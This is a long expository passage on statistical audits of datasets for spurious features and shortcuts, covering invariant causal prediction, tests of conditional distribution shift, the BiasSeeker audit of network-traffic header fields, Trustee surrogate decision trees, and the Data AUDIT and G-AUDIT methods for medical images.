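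The direction of cause is not always obvious. In SNLI, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label helped to cause the words, even though a sentence's words might seem to determine its label. When the direction is unclear, the odds ratio seems the safest choice to test, since a change in the frequency of the label or the feature does not by itself alter it. But a stable odds ratio does not make a model's probabilities correct. A model trained where half the patients are ill could, if used where illness is rarer, give an 80% chance of illness to patients whose real chance is 31%. An unstable feature may also still belong to the task, whichever relation the auditor tests.

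### Testing sets of features

A feature's association with the label can change because some other feature has changed. Testing features one at a time cannot reveal this, so some methods test whole sets. The best known is *invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, designed to find the direct causes of a variable. It has two steps:

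1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of the label given those features is the same in all environments.
2. Keep only the features that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers are ill at every hospital. Half of hospital A's patients smoke, compared with a quarter of hospital C's. As before, hospital A tags the films of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whether or not they smoke. Hospital C tags every second film.

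| Set of features | Hospital A | Hospital C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of patients ill | 40% ill | Fails |
| Tag | 80% of tagged patients ill | 40% ill | Fails |
| Smoking | 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers ill | The same | Passes |
| Smoking and tag | 90% of tagged smokers ill | 70% ill | Fails |

Only the set containing smoking alone passes, so the method returns smoking. If the records also included blood group, and blood group were unrelated to the illness, the set of smoking and blood group would pass too. The method would still return smoking, because it is the only feature in both sets.

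The method assumes that some set of measured features has the same relation to the label in every environment. The label's direct causes form such a set if the environments differ only in ways that don't directly affect the label. This condition would fail if, for example, hospitals diagnosed pneumonia by different criteria. Unmeasured influences on the label also must not differ between environments or depend on the measured causes. The features can have any distribution in each environment, and the auditor doesn't need to know what makes the environments different.

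Peters and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and each test has a 5% significance level, there is at least a 95% probability that every feature in the result belongs to the stable set. The result contains only the features common to all passing sets, so it must lie inside the stable set whenever that set passes, and the stable set fails its test at most 5% of the time. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because mistakes about other sets can only remove features from the result. In simulations of 100 kinds of causal system, the method's error rate stayed at 5% or below, while the rates of the alternatives reached 40% or more.

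The method often returns few features or none. If hospital C had as many smokers as hospital A, half the patients would be ill in both. The empty set would then pass, so the method would return no features. The same happens with data from a single environment. An auditor therefore can't treat every feature missing from the result as spurious. A missing feature may be a cause that went undetected because the environments were too similar, or it may be an effect of the label, like the shadow on the lung. Because the method selects causes of the label, it is unsuitable for diagnosis from images, where nearly every useful feature is an effect of the illness.

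A set of features can also pass the test when some of them are irrelevant to the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, if the environments are varied enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. These sets can include any number of irrelevant features. In simulations with eight features, three of them causes, Patel added one unrelated feature to the three causes, and the enlarged set passed 92% to 100% of the time.

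If the environments vary less, effects of the label can pass an invariance test too. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) uses this in its "stable blanket", a set of features that carries as much information about the label as possible while its relation to the label stays the same. The set can include effects of the label if the way the label produces them doesn't change. For example, a chest tube could be a stable but still spurious predictor of a collapsed lung if every hospital treated the condition in the same way and the measured causes accounted for any difference in how common it was.

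The method also becomes impractical with many features, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets to test. Nobody could test every set of SNLI's 28,000 words. When Peters and colleagues applied the method to 6,170 yeast genes, they first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested only sets of up to three.

### When no two examples match

In the smoking example, the auditor can compare tagged smokers in one hospital with tagged smokers in the other. With dozens of features, or with measurements such as age and blood pressure, few patients have an exact match. The auditor must then compare patients who are only similar, and a difference in their features can look like a change in how the features relate to the label.

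Patel tried several tests on sets that were stable by construction, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the linear simulations, a test that grouped examples by a fitted model's predictions raised a false alarm 49% of the time, and the generalised covariance measure did so every time. The generalised covariance measure needs an estimate of the probability that an example comes from each environment, which is unreliable when the environments are easy to tell apart. Patel's preferred test had false-alarm rates between 6% and 9%. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on these rates, because a test that wrongly rejects the true set can let other features into the result.

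Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a measure that avoids matching. The auditor pools two datasets and trains two classifiers to guess which dataset each example came from. One receives only the features, and the other also receives the label. If adding the label improves the guesses, the relation between features and label differs between the datasets. The measure is the difference between the two classifiers' average log loss on new examples. With perfect classifiers, this equals the mutual information between dataset and label given the features.

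Hospitals A and B each have 500 tagged films, so knowing that a film is tagged leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which hospital it came from. Also knowing the diagnosis reduces that uncertainty to 0.927 bits. The measure is the difference, 0.073 bits, where 0 would mean no change in the relation between hospitals and 1 is the maximum.

A more obvious approach, training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other, can indicate that the relation to the label has changed when only the inputs have. Oda found that such a score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs of two datasets moved apart, although the relation stayed the same, because the models made mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The two-classifier measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. On 202 pairs of datasets, both this measure and an older estimate of the same quantity, which relies on similar examples, separated changes in the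 relation from changes in the inputs without error. In another experiment on made-up data, the older estimate got worse at 64 features and was no better than chance at 256. The classifiers still worked at 256 features, after Oda replaced one standard type with another.

The measure is unreliable when the features alone reveal which dataset an example came from. The label then can't add any information about the source, so a result near zero is uninformative. This is probably true of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, since most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source. An auditor could still apply the measure to a short list of named features, such as the tag and the patient's age.

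Oda's measure estimates the size of a change. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) presents a test that gives a p-value and, like Oda's measure, uses two helper models. One predicts which population an example belongs to. The other predicts a quantity derived from the outcome by flow matching, a technique from generative modelling. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations, the errors of the two models are uncorrelated at every value of their inputs. The test checks whether this holds, and it too requires the populations to cover the same range of feature values.

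### When the label causes the image

In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) study a case that invariant causal prediction handles badly, where the label helps to cause the input. In their example, doctors use a photograph of the retina to diagnose diabetic eye disease. The disease affects the picture, and so do camera quality and the patient's sex. The hospital also records many other facts about the patient. Zheng and Makar want to find which recorded properties could act as shortcuts, using data from a single environment.

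They keep a property only if it passes two tests. First, it must be associated with the label when all the other recorded properties are held fixed. Second, it must be associated with the image when the label and the remaining properties are held fixed. High sugar intake, for example, can cause the disease, but it probably leaves no separate trace in the photograph, so a model could not use it as a shortcut. The properties that pass both tests form what the paper calls a sufficient set. If training breaks the association between these properties and the label, the ideal model has the same expected error however that association changes later.

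Tests of this kind lose power when one of the variables is as large as an image. Zheng and Makar therefore train a helper model on half the data to predict the recorded properties from the image, and use its predictions in place of the image when testing the other half. They tried this on pictures of land birds and water birds with two planted shortcuts. The background matched the type of bird about 75% of the time, and small black patches matched it about 65% of the time. Ten other recorded properties affected the label but not the picture. The procedure found exactly the two shortcuts in all ten simulations. When the test used the full image instead, it found both shortcuts in one simulation and only one of them in the other nine.

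These tests do not show that any association changes between environments. Zheng and Makar treat the association between the shortcut and the label as suspect because they assume that neither causes the other. A chest tube violates this assumption, because the collapsed lung is the reason for the tube. The method also misses unrecorded shortcuts and needs examples of every combination of shortcut and label. If every ill patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, reweighting the X-rays could not separate the tag from the illness.

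### Too little data

Detecting a change in an association takes more data than detecting the association. Suppose hospitals A and B had 20 films each, in the same proportions as before. Their odds ratios would still be 16 and 1, but *z* would fall from 13.7 to 1.94, just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios would run from about 1 to 265. Such data are compatible with both no change and a very large one, so the auditor should report the interval and not conclude that the association is stable.

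Detecting a smaller difference between hospitals takes a far larger sample. If half the films have a tag and half the patients are ill, a thousand films are plenty to detect an odds ratio of 2. But a thousand films from each of two hospitals would usually be too few to distinguish an odds ratio of 2 from one of 1.5. The auditor would need about 3,100 from each for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Differences are even harder to detect when the feature is rare, because the smallest count in the table contributes most to the standard error. If one hospital has only four healthy tagged patients, the standard error of its log odds ratio is at least 0.5, no matter how many untagged films there are.

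The consequences of having too little data depend on how the auditor uses the test. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features common to every set that passes, so when data are scarce, too many sets pass and fewer features remain. In one of Patel's simulations with 500 examples, an average of 25 of the 210 four-feature sets passed, and no feature was common to all passing sets. With 2,000 examples, only four such sets passed on average. Identifying too few causes is a fairly harmless error. An auditor who clears every feature that shows no significant change makes the opposite error of clearing spurious features, and does so most often where data are scarcest.

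Merging similar environments gives each test more data, but according to Peters and colleagues, it also removes differences that could have exposed an unstable relation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show for a family of linear models that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments. Halving the difference quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. As a quick check before any elaborate analysis, they suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, taking the gap between the highest and lowest, and finding the median gap across features. The tag's correlation is 0.6 in hospital A and 0 in hospital B, so its gap is 0.6. The median can be close to zero when one feature is very unstable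 and the rest are not, so an auditor should also look at the largest gaps.

### Environments that share a bias

If every hospital tagged its sickest patients, the odds ratios would be similar across hospitals and the tag would pass every test of stability. Zhou and colleagues show that when spurious associations are the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to distinguish spurious features from stable ones.

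Language datasets often share spurious patterns because their makers use similar instructions. In 2022 Tianlu Wang and colleagues proposed a method that looks for spurious words by comparing model attributions across datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this assumes the pattern is missing from at least one of the datasets, which is rarely true when the bias comes from a shared way of collecting annotations. For example, the word "never" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, and its odds ratio with contradiction in MNLI is 2.86, so a comparison of the two datasets could easily classify it as a stable cue.

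The objection applies equally to tests on the data alone. The environments must differ in the process that created the association, and a different name or location is not evidence that they do. For the chest tube, X-rays taken on arrival in the emergency department would be a more useful comparison than X-rays from a second hospital. For "never", it would be useful to compare sentences that people wrote for some other purpose and labelled afterwards. Choosing such an environment requires a guess about where the bias comes from.

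### No record of the environments

Many datasets come as a single file with no record of their sources. Splitting them at random does not help, because both halves contain the same associations. Sometimes another recorded variable can serve as the environment, such as the date of the X-ray or the identity of the annotator. Peters and colleagues require that the label not affect this variable. Splitting by date usually meets this condition, but splitting by ward does not if doctors send the sickest patients to particular wards, because the split would then change the relation between the causes and the illness.

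When no such variable exists, some methods infer the environments from a reference model's mistakes. They train a model that tends to learn the easiest pattern, then separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose the reference model for hospital A labels every tagged film "ill" and every other film "healthy". It is right on 400 tagged films of ill patients and 400 untagged films of healthy ones, and wrong on 100 tagged films of healthy patients and 100 untagged films of ill ones. The tag predicts illness perfectly in the first group and health perfectly in the second, so its association with illness appears highly unstable.

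But the same would happen to any feature that the reference model used. If the model had learned to diagnose pneumonia from the shadow on the lung, the split would make the shadow look just as unstable. The split also depends on the label, because it separates films by whether the model is right. This breaks the condition that Peters and colleagues set, so the p-values from a test of equal odds ratios are no longer valid. Ravuru and Srivastava call the model's errors an "opaque proxy" for the real groups, since the split does not identify the feature responsible. The method can still help train a second model that avoids the reference model's mistakes. As an audit, however, it depends on a model trained on the task, and a different reference model could divide the same films differently.

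## What did a statistical audit of network traffic find?

Network traffic is well suited to a data audit because every packet has many named fields. Wang and colleagues ran their audit tool, BiasSeeker, on 19 public datasets, then tested some of the suspicious fields on two trained models.

A network operator may want to classify encrypted traffic to learn which app sent it, whether malware produced it, or what people are doing through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Because encryption hides a packet's contents, or payload, a classifier must rely mostly on the size and timing of packets and on their headers, which hold the information needed for delivery. It usually labels a whole *flow*, meaning all the packets that two programs exchange over one connection.

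Headers also contain information about how researchers collected the data. Many datasets come from running known apps one after another on a few machines, so each app has its own addresses and time of day. According to *SoK*, a review of the field (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), the most revealing header fields include IP addresses, which identify the machines, and the server name, which identifies the website or service the user wants. The server name appears at the start of many encrypted connections, and dataset makers often take their labels from it.

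Several other fields belong to TCP, a protocol for reliable delivery. TCP numbers the bytes it sends from a random starting point, so the leading digits of the sequence numbers stay almost constant within a connection. TCP timestamps usually count from the moment the device started, so apps recorded at different times have timestamps in different ranges. The window size, the amount of data a receiver is ready to accept, varies with congestion.

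### Ranking and sorting the fields

Earlier classifiers dealt with this problem by deleting a fixed list of fields. Wang and colleagues object that such lists ignore how the fields behave in a particular dataset. BiasSeeker works as follows:

1. A standard program, tshark, splits each packet into its fields.
2. BiasSeeker converts every value to a number. An IP address becomes a single integer, and each website gets an index number.
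3. It drops fields that hardly vary and trivial ones, such as the packet's position in the recording.
4. It calculates the AMI (the chance-corrected mutual information) between each remaining field and the label, and ranks the fields.
5. Someone who knows the protocols reviews the top of the list and sorts the suspicious fields into three categories.

| Category | Main fields | Reason for suspicion |
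|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, server name | They identify the machines or reveal how the dataset makers assigned the labels |
| Relative artifacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | Their absolute values identify a connection or a time of recording, though the differences between packets can be informative |
| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksums, time to live | They depend on the network or on error checking, and have little to do with the app |

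(A port number identifies the program at each end of a connection. A checksum helps to detect transmission errors. Time to live is a counter that each router reduces by one, so that lost packets do not circulate forever.)

Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks (VPN traffic, malware and encrypted apps). The malware datasets also had high scores for the destination's hardware address and the window size, while the app datasets had high scores for timestamps, sequence numbers and fields from the start of the encrypted connection. Wickramasinghe and colleagues had already listed nearly all of these fields by reasoning from the protocol standards. The audit also measures how much each field matters in a given dataset, and it gives the expert a short list to review instead of hundreds of fields.

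Wang and colleagues review only the top-ranked fields, arguing that a shortcut must share some information with the label. But a field that shares information with the label can still rank too low for anyone to review it, and two fields can together predict a label that neither predicts alone.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the classifier's purpose. Wang and colleagues accept that the server name may be a legitimate clue to which app is running, although malware can easily change it. They also see a case for keeping addresses in a factory network whose layout never changes.

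### Two follow-up measures

BiasSeeker tests for relative artifacts by comparing a field's AMI before and after converting absolute values to differences. For example, if a connection starts at sequence number 3,000,000,000 and sends 500-byte packets, the next two sequence numbers are 3,000,000,500 and 3,000,001,000. Counting from the start of the connection gives 0, 500 and 1,000, which preserves the packet sizes and removes the arbitrary starting point. If the AMI falls, the absolute values were more strongly associated with the label than the differences are.

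The fall was largest in the malware datasets, especially for timestamps, and smallest in the VPN datasets. Wang and colleagues concluded that sequence and acknowledgement numbers are not strong shortcuts in VPN traffic. However, the size of the fall is hard to interpret because a raw sequence number nearly identifies its connection, which inflates an AMI calculated packet by packet. Timestamps are a more serious concern because a device's clock keeps running from one connection to the next.

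For the task-agnostic fields, BiasSeeker measures how much a field's distribution differs between two datasets. It does this separately for each label *y* and averages the results over the set of labels *C*:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{avg}}(X)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_1(X\mid y)\,\|\,P_2(X\mid y)\big)$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(P₁/P₂) over values drawn from P₁. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

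Wang and colleagues applied this measure to recordings of the same apps on two networks. One was stable and ran at 100 megabits per second. The other ran at 10 megabits per second, lost 2.5% to 5% of its packets, and had a delay of about 200 milliseconds.

| Field | Divergence between the two networks |
|---|---|
| TCP window size | 2.36 |
| TCP flags (markers such as "start" and "end") | 0.53 |
| TCP length | 0.06 |
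| IP length | 0.05 |

The window size clearly depends on the network, but its association with the label may not have changed. Suppose the window size were unrelated to the app on either network, and the slow network halved it for every app. The divergence would be high, but the association would be zero on both networks. Or suppose the typical window were 64 kilobytes for a video app and 32 for a chat app on the fast network, and 16 and 8 on the slow one. The window size would distinguish the apps equally well on both networks, but a model that had learned to call anything above 48 kilobytes "video" would fail on the slow one. A shift of this kind can therefore do harm even when the association is just as strong.

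A low divergence is more informative. If every app has the same distribution of packet lengths on both networks, the relation between packet length and app can change only through label shift. The divergence of 0.06 for TCP length is therefore fairly good evidence that this relation is stable between these two networks. To test whether the window size's relation to the label changed, an auditor could calculate the AMI on each network separately or use Oda's two-classifier measure.

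### Masking the suspicious fields

Wang and colleagues masked these fields in six of the datasets to test whether the fields affect a classifier. They set each field to zero or randomised it, and for relative artifacts they also tried keeping only the differences. They used a decision tree, which classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions, and NetMamba, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a flow's first five packets. From each dataset they took up to 500 flows per class, using 80% for training and 10% for testing, and they averaged the results of three runs.

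Setting the addresses and ports to zero lowered the accuracy of both models in every dataset:

| Dataset | NetMamba, all fields | NetMamba, masked | Decision tree, all fields | Decision tree, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 0.947 | 0.921 | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.956 |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 0.885 | 0.831 | 0.913 | 0.859 |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
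| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.981 | 0.965 |
| Ransomware (malware) | 0.391 | 0.287 | 0.381 | 0.272 |

The drop on ISCXVPN2016 is about 33 of the 612 flows in each test. The Ransomware dataset has ten equally common classes, so guessing would score 0.1. The addresses and ports accounted for about a third of NetMamba's advantage over guessing.

Many other maskings made little difference, and some raised accuracy. Without sequence and acknowledgement numbers, NetMamba's accuracy on Ransomware rose from 0.391 to 0.414. In Wang and colleagues' results, setting the server name to zero improved NetMamba's accuracy in three of the six datasets, although they write that removing it lowered accuracy in all six. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. On SurfsharkVPN, where each test had 150 flows, the improvement from 0.962 to 0.978 means two or three more flows were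 classified correctly.

Wang and colleagues had concluded from the AMI analysis that sequence and acknowledgement numbers were not strong shortcuts in VPN traffic, but setting them to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy on SurfsharkVPN from 0.962 to 0.857. Keeping only the differences gave 0.870, so the loss came mainly from removing the absolute values. The decision tree's accuracy barely changed. NetMamba may have found a pattern that AMI missed, or the altered numbers may have conflicted with what it had learned from other traffic earlier in training.

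The results also depend on how the fields are masked. NetMamba scored 0.782 on ISCXVPN2016 when addresses and ports were randomised, and 0.831 when they were set to zero. Both methods hide the original addresses, and Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drops from randomising to added noise. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure how much information a field contains.

### Did they retrain the models?

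Wang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the models after each masking. They describe the masking as part of preparing the input and mention the resources that fine-tuning requires, which suggests that they did. Whether they retrained affects what the accuracies mean, as Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Shortcut in Generalization* when they set IP addresses to zero with and without retraining. Their scores are F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes and given in percent. YaTC and ET-BERT are two other pretrained traffic classifiers.

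| Model and dataset | Original | Zero in the test only | Zero in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC2016 | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| YaTC, USTC-TFC2016 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

NetMamba lost 13 points when zeros replaced the addresses in the test data only. Either the trained model relied on the addresses, or it handled the zeros badly because they were not in its training data. Retraining with the zeros recovered all 13 points, so other bytes in the same data could replace the addresses. ET-BERT recovered only part of its loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that the addresses held information available nowhere else, that the zeros did not suit ET-BERT's pretraining, or both.

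A test with retraining therefore measures whether a field is replaceable, and gives little evidence of whether the original model relied on it. If Wang and colleagues did retrain, their unmasked models could have relied heavily on addresses despite the small drops in performance.

Yu and colleagues also found that a field can rank highly and still be replaceable. They ranked the fields of CSTNET-TLS1.3 by four methods, including mutual information, with three random seeds each. The destination address was among the top five in eight of the twelve rankings, but a simple classifier scored 0.4 points higher when they retrained it without that field. The classifier scored 22.4 points lower when they removed the source address.

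### Accuracy on the same capture

Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test flows come from the same recording campaign. A drop in accuracy after masking a field and retraining is evidence that the field helped predict the label in that campaign. It does not show that the field is spurious, since removing a legitimate feature would also lower accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the model may have switched to another shortcut.

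Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC2016 used none of the encryption protocols they checked for. NetMamba received up to 240 bytes of payload from each packet, so even with the headers masked, it may still have had readable text to learn from.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the models depended on recognising machines. They split the flows so that no machine opened connections in both the training and test data. NetMamba's score fell from 72.6 to 23.6 on ISCXVPN2016 and from 98.7 to 75.4 on USTC-TFC2016. Some of this loss may come from training on too few machines, but a random split clearly gives a poor estimate of performance on new machines.

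Wang and colleagues say BiasSeeker improves transfer to new conditions, but they report no experiment that trains a model in one environment and tests it in another. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) include such a test in their method in *ShortcutCatcher*. They train a model, identify its five most important features, and retrain it without each of these in turn. They then permanently remove the feature whose absence most improves accuracy on a second, labelled dataset from different conditions, and repeat the process. They use a third dataset for the final test.

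On the VPN traffic from ISCXVPN2016, the original model scored an F1 of 88.0 on held-out flows from the training period but 11.0 on later flows, which is no better than guessing among the six classes. Removing features raised the F1 on later flows to 43.7. This is much stronger evidence that the removed features were harmful than any result from a single capture, though its strength depends on how well the later flows represent actual use.

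Their method also exposed a fault in two datasets of app traffic. The recording machines had offloaded TCP checksum calculation to their network hardware, so every packet in a flow was recorded with the same checksum, which identified the flow. Wang and colleagues, working mostly with other datasets, had judged that checksums varied little between environments.

### Trustee: reading the model instead

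BiasSeeker's designers present it as an alternative to tools that explain a trained classifier, including Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed for network operators. Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier, so that an expert can read the tree. It needs only the classifier's predictions and a dataset, preferably the training data:

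1. Record the classifier's answer for every example.
2. Train a tree on a random sample to reproduce those answers, whether or not they are correct.
3. Find examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the data again with the classifier's answers. Repeat steps 2 and 3, about 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest *fidelity*, or agreement with the classifier.
4. Cut the tree down to the branches that cover the most examples, usually ten.
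5. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times and choose the tree that agrees best with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the predictions of a neural network that distinguished VPN from other traffic in the ISCX dataset with a reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A tree with only three splits reproduced all the network's predictions on the test data. The first split used byte 49 of the input. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked an Ethernet header, which shifted all the later bytes. Byte 49 was therefore a protocol number in most VPN examples and part of a hardware address in the rest, so the tree had separated the two classes by a difference in file format.

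But the network did not depend on those three bytes alone. When Jacobs and colleagues changed them in the VPN examples to resemble other traffic, the F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes. They concluded that the network had several shortcuts available. A tree can match a classifier perfectly on a dataset and still use different features, if those features always occur together in that dataset. The drop to 0.398 is also hard to interpret, because random bytes may cause errors whether or not the network relied on the original ones.

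In another case, a model for detecting attacks used the time-to-live field. The attacks in its dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, and two of the attacking machines ran operating systems with different starting values for this field. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and other prominent fields, retraining each time, until only some optional TCP fields remained. The retrained model still reached an F1 score of 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, the original model averaged 0.282.

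Jacobs and colleagues got their clearest result by generating new data. A classifier had a perfect score for detecting Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. The attacker in the dataset had never closed the connection between messages, which gave the attack traffic unusual timing. They generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the classifier missed all of them.

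In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, the same group (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) later reported on nine models from eight published papers. They judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to how researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. They had chosen the papers informally, so their results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

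Wang and colleagues object that the findings of methods like Trustee depend on the particular classifier and explanation technique, and that a supposedly interpretable model may be no easier to understand. (They describe Trustee as producing random forests, though it produces a single tree.) The VPN case supports the first objection, because even a tree with perfect fidelity did not fully explain the network. The second applies to the full tree for the Heartbleed classifier, which had 899 nodes and which an expert could read only after pruning. Willinger and colleagues accept that a decision tree cannot adequately imitate every model. But BiasSeeker also needs an expert to interpret its results.

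BiasSeeker might not have found the same faults either. It uses a program that locates each field wherever it lies in the packet, so its ranking would not have shown the shifted bytes, although it might have shown the missing hardware addresses. Heartbleed was too rare to noticeably affect a ranking across all classes. The test data contained three examples of it and 680,000 of one other attack, so identifying Heartbleed perfectly would have added less than 0.0001 bits to a feature's mutual information.

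## How can features be audited when they are not columns in a table?

Network packets come divided into named fields, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels and a review is a string of words. Testing every pixel against the label would not help much, because a hospital's tag can appear anywhere on the film. Many datasets include recorded facts about each example, such as the patient's age or the date of the image, and the auditor can test those instead. Without such records, the auditor can remove the part of the input that matters for the task and check whether the label is still predictable, or have a program propose features described in words.

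### Using recorded attributes

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, proposed a way to screen medical images for shortcuts using recorded attributes. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. Both versions calculate two numbers for each attribute:

- *Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, corrected for chance much as AMI is. Calculating it requires only the records, not the images.
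- *Detectability* is how well a helper model can recover the attribute from the input.

An attribute needs both utility and detectability to become a shortcut. Zheng and Makar's two tests check for a similar combination, but they give a yes or no for each property, while utility and detectability give a ranking.

To measure detectability, the auditor splits the dataset into several parts, often three. The auditor trains a helper on all but one part, uses it to predict the attribute for the part left out, and repeats this for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a helper that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the recorded values, again corrected for chance.

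### When to condition on the label

A helper can appear to detect an attribute that is not in the image. Suppose 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a certain insurance plan. A helper that could diagnose illness perfectly from the lungs could guess the plan correctly 80% of the time, even if the image contained no direct sign of the plan.

Pavlak and colleagues showed this with an "invisible artifact". They gave each photograph of a skin lesion a made-up attribute correlated with malignancy, without changing the photographs. When the correlation was strong enough, helpers predicted the attribute well above chance. The remedy is to condition on the label by measuring the mutual information separately among malignant and benign lesions and averaging the results. Every confidence interval then included zero. In the insurance example, the helper makes the same guess for every ill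 patient, so within that group its guesses contain no information about the plan.

Conditioning did not make the test much less sensitive to real traces. When Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images, the test still detected noise so faint that the helper's AUC was only 0.71.

G-AUDIT instead conditions on the label by training a separate helper for each one. Drenkow and colleagues then pool all the predictions before calculating the mutual information, so the result can still reflect the label. The helper for ill patients would always predict that the patient has the plan, the helper for healthy patients would always predict that the patient does not, and together they would again be right 80% of the time. Calculating the information within each label, as Data AUDIT does, avoids this problem.

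All this assumes that the label causes the input, as a disease causes the appearance of a lesion. When the input causes the label, conditioning on the label creates the error it was meant to remove. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting death from medical records. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have an infection and 200 have a wound, the two are unrelated, and everyone with either one dies. Of the 200 infected patients, 40 also have a wound, the same 20% as among the uninfected. But among the 360 patients who died, all 160 without an infection have a wound, compared with 40 of the 200 with an infection. A helper given only infection status could therefore predict wounds among the dead, although the two are unrelated among patients overall. The label is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes appear related. For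 such tasks, Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability without conditioning.

If the direction of cause is unclear, an auditor can do both. Drenkow and colleagues did so for 5,201 excerpts from doctors' notes, labelled for stigmatising language about patients, and the results differed little. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that used specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because in this hospital system all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

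Conditioning also fails when the attribute and the label match perfectly. If every ill patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, the tag would not vary within either group, so its conditional detectability would be zero even if it covered half the film. Pavlak and colleagues found that detectability fell as utility rose. An auditor should therefore inspect any attribute with very high utility, whatever its detectability.

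### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
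| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The helper could not measure the original height directly because the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so some other trace of the original format must have survived.

Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no association with malignancy in this collection, so a model could not gain from using it alone. A model can still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others, even when malignancy is equally common in all of them. Age is a genuine risk factor for skin cancer, and Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location out of their own ranking for this reason. In HAM10000, another collection of skin lesions, they ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, ahead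 of skin colour, rulers in the picture and ink markings on the skin.

If half the lesions were malignant, a marker that matched the label 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05. To estimate how much harm a feature with this utility could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious artificial marker to the images and varied how often it matched the label. They trained a task model at each setting and tested it twice, once with the marker as in training and once with the marker always indicating the wrong label. When the marker had the same utility as the year, height or width, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test.

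They call this an approximate upper bound. A real clinic is unlikely to reverse the association completely, so the loss from any one attribute would probably be smaller. But the bound applies to one attribute at a time, and a model could use several together.

Data AUDIT offers more direct evidence that an artifact's utility and detectability predict harm. Pavlak and colleagues planted artifacts in skin images, using 36 combinations of artifact type and strength of association, and the test detected 32 of them. The other four involved mild image compression, which changed the task models' AUC by only 0.0003 on average. When artifacts with equal utility were compared in pairs, the more detectable one caused the larger loss in roughly 86% to 90% of pairs (Kendall's tau between 0.72 and 0.80).

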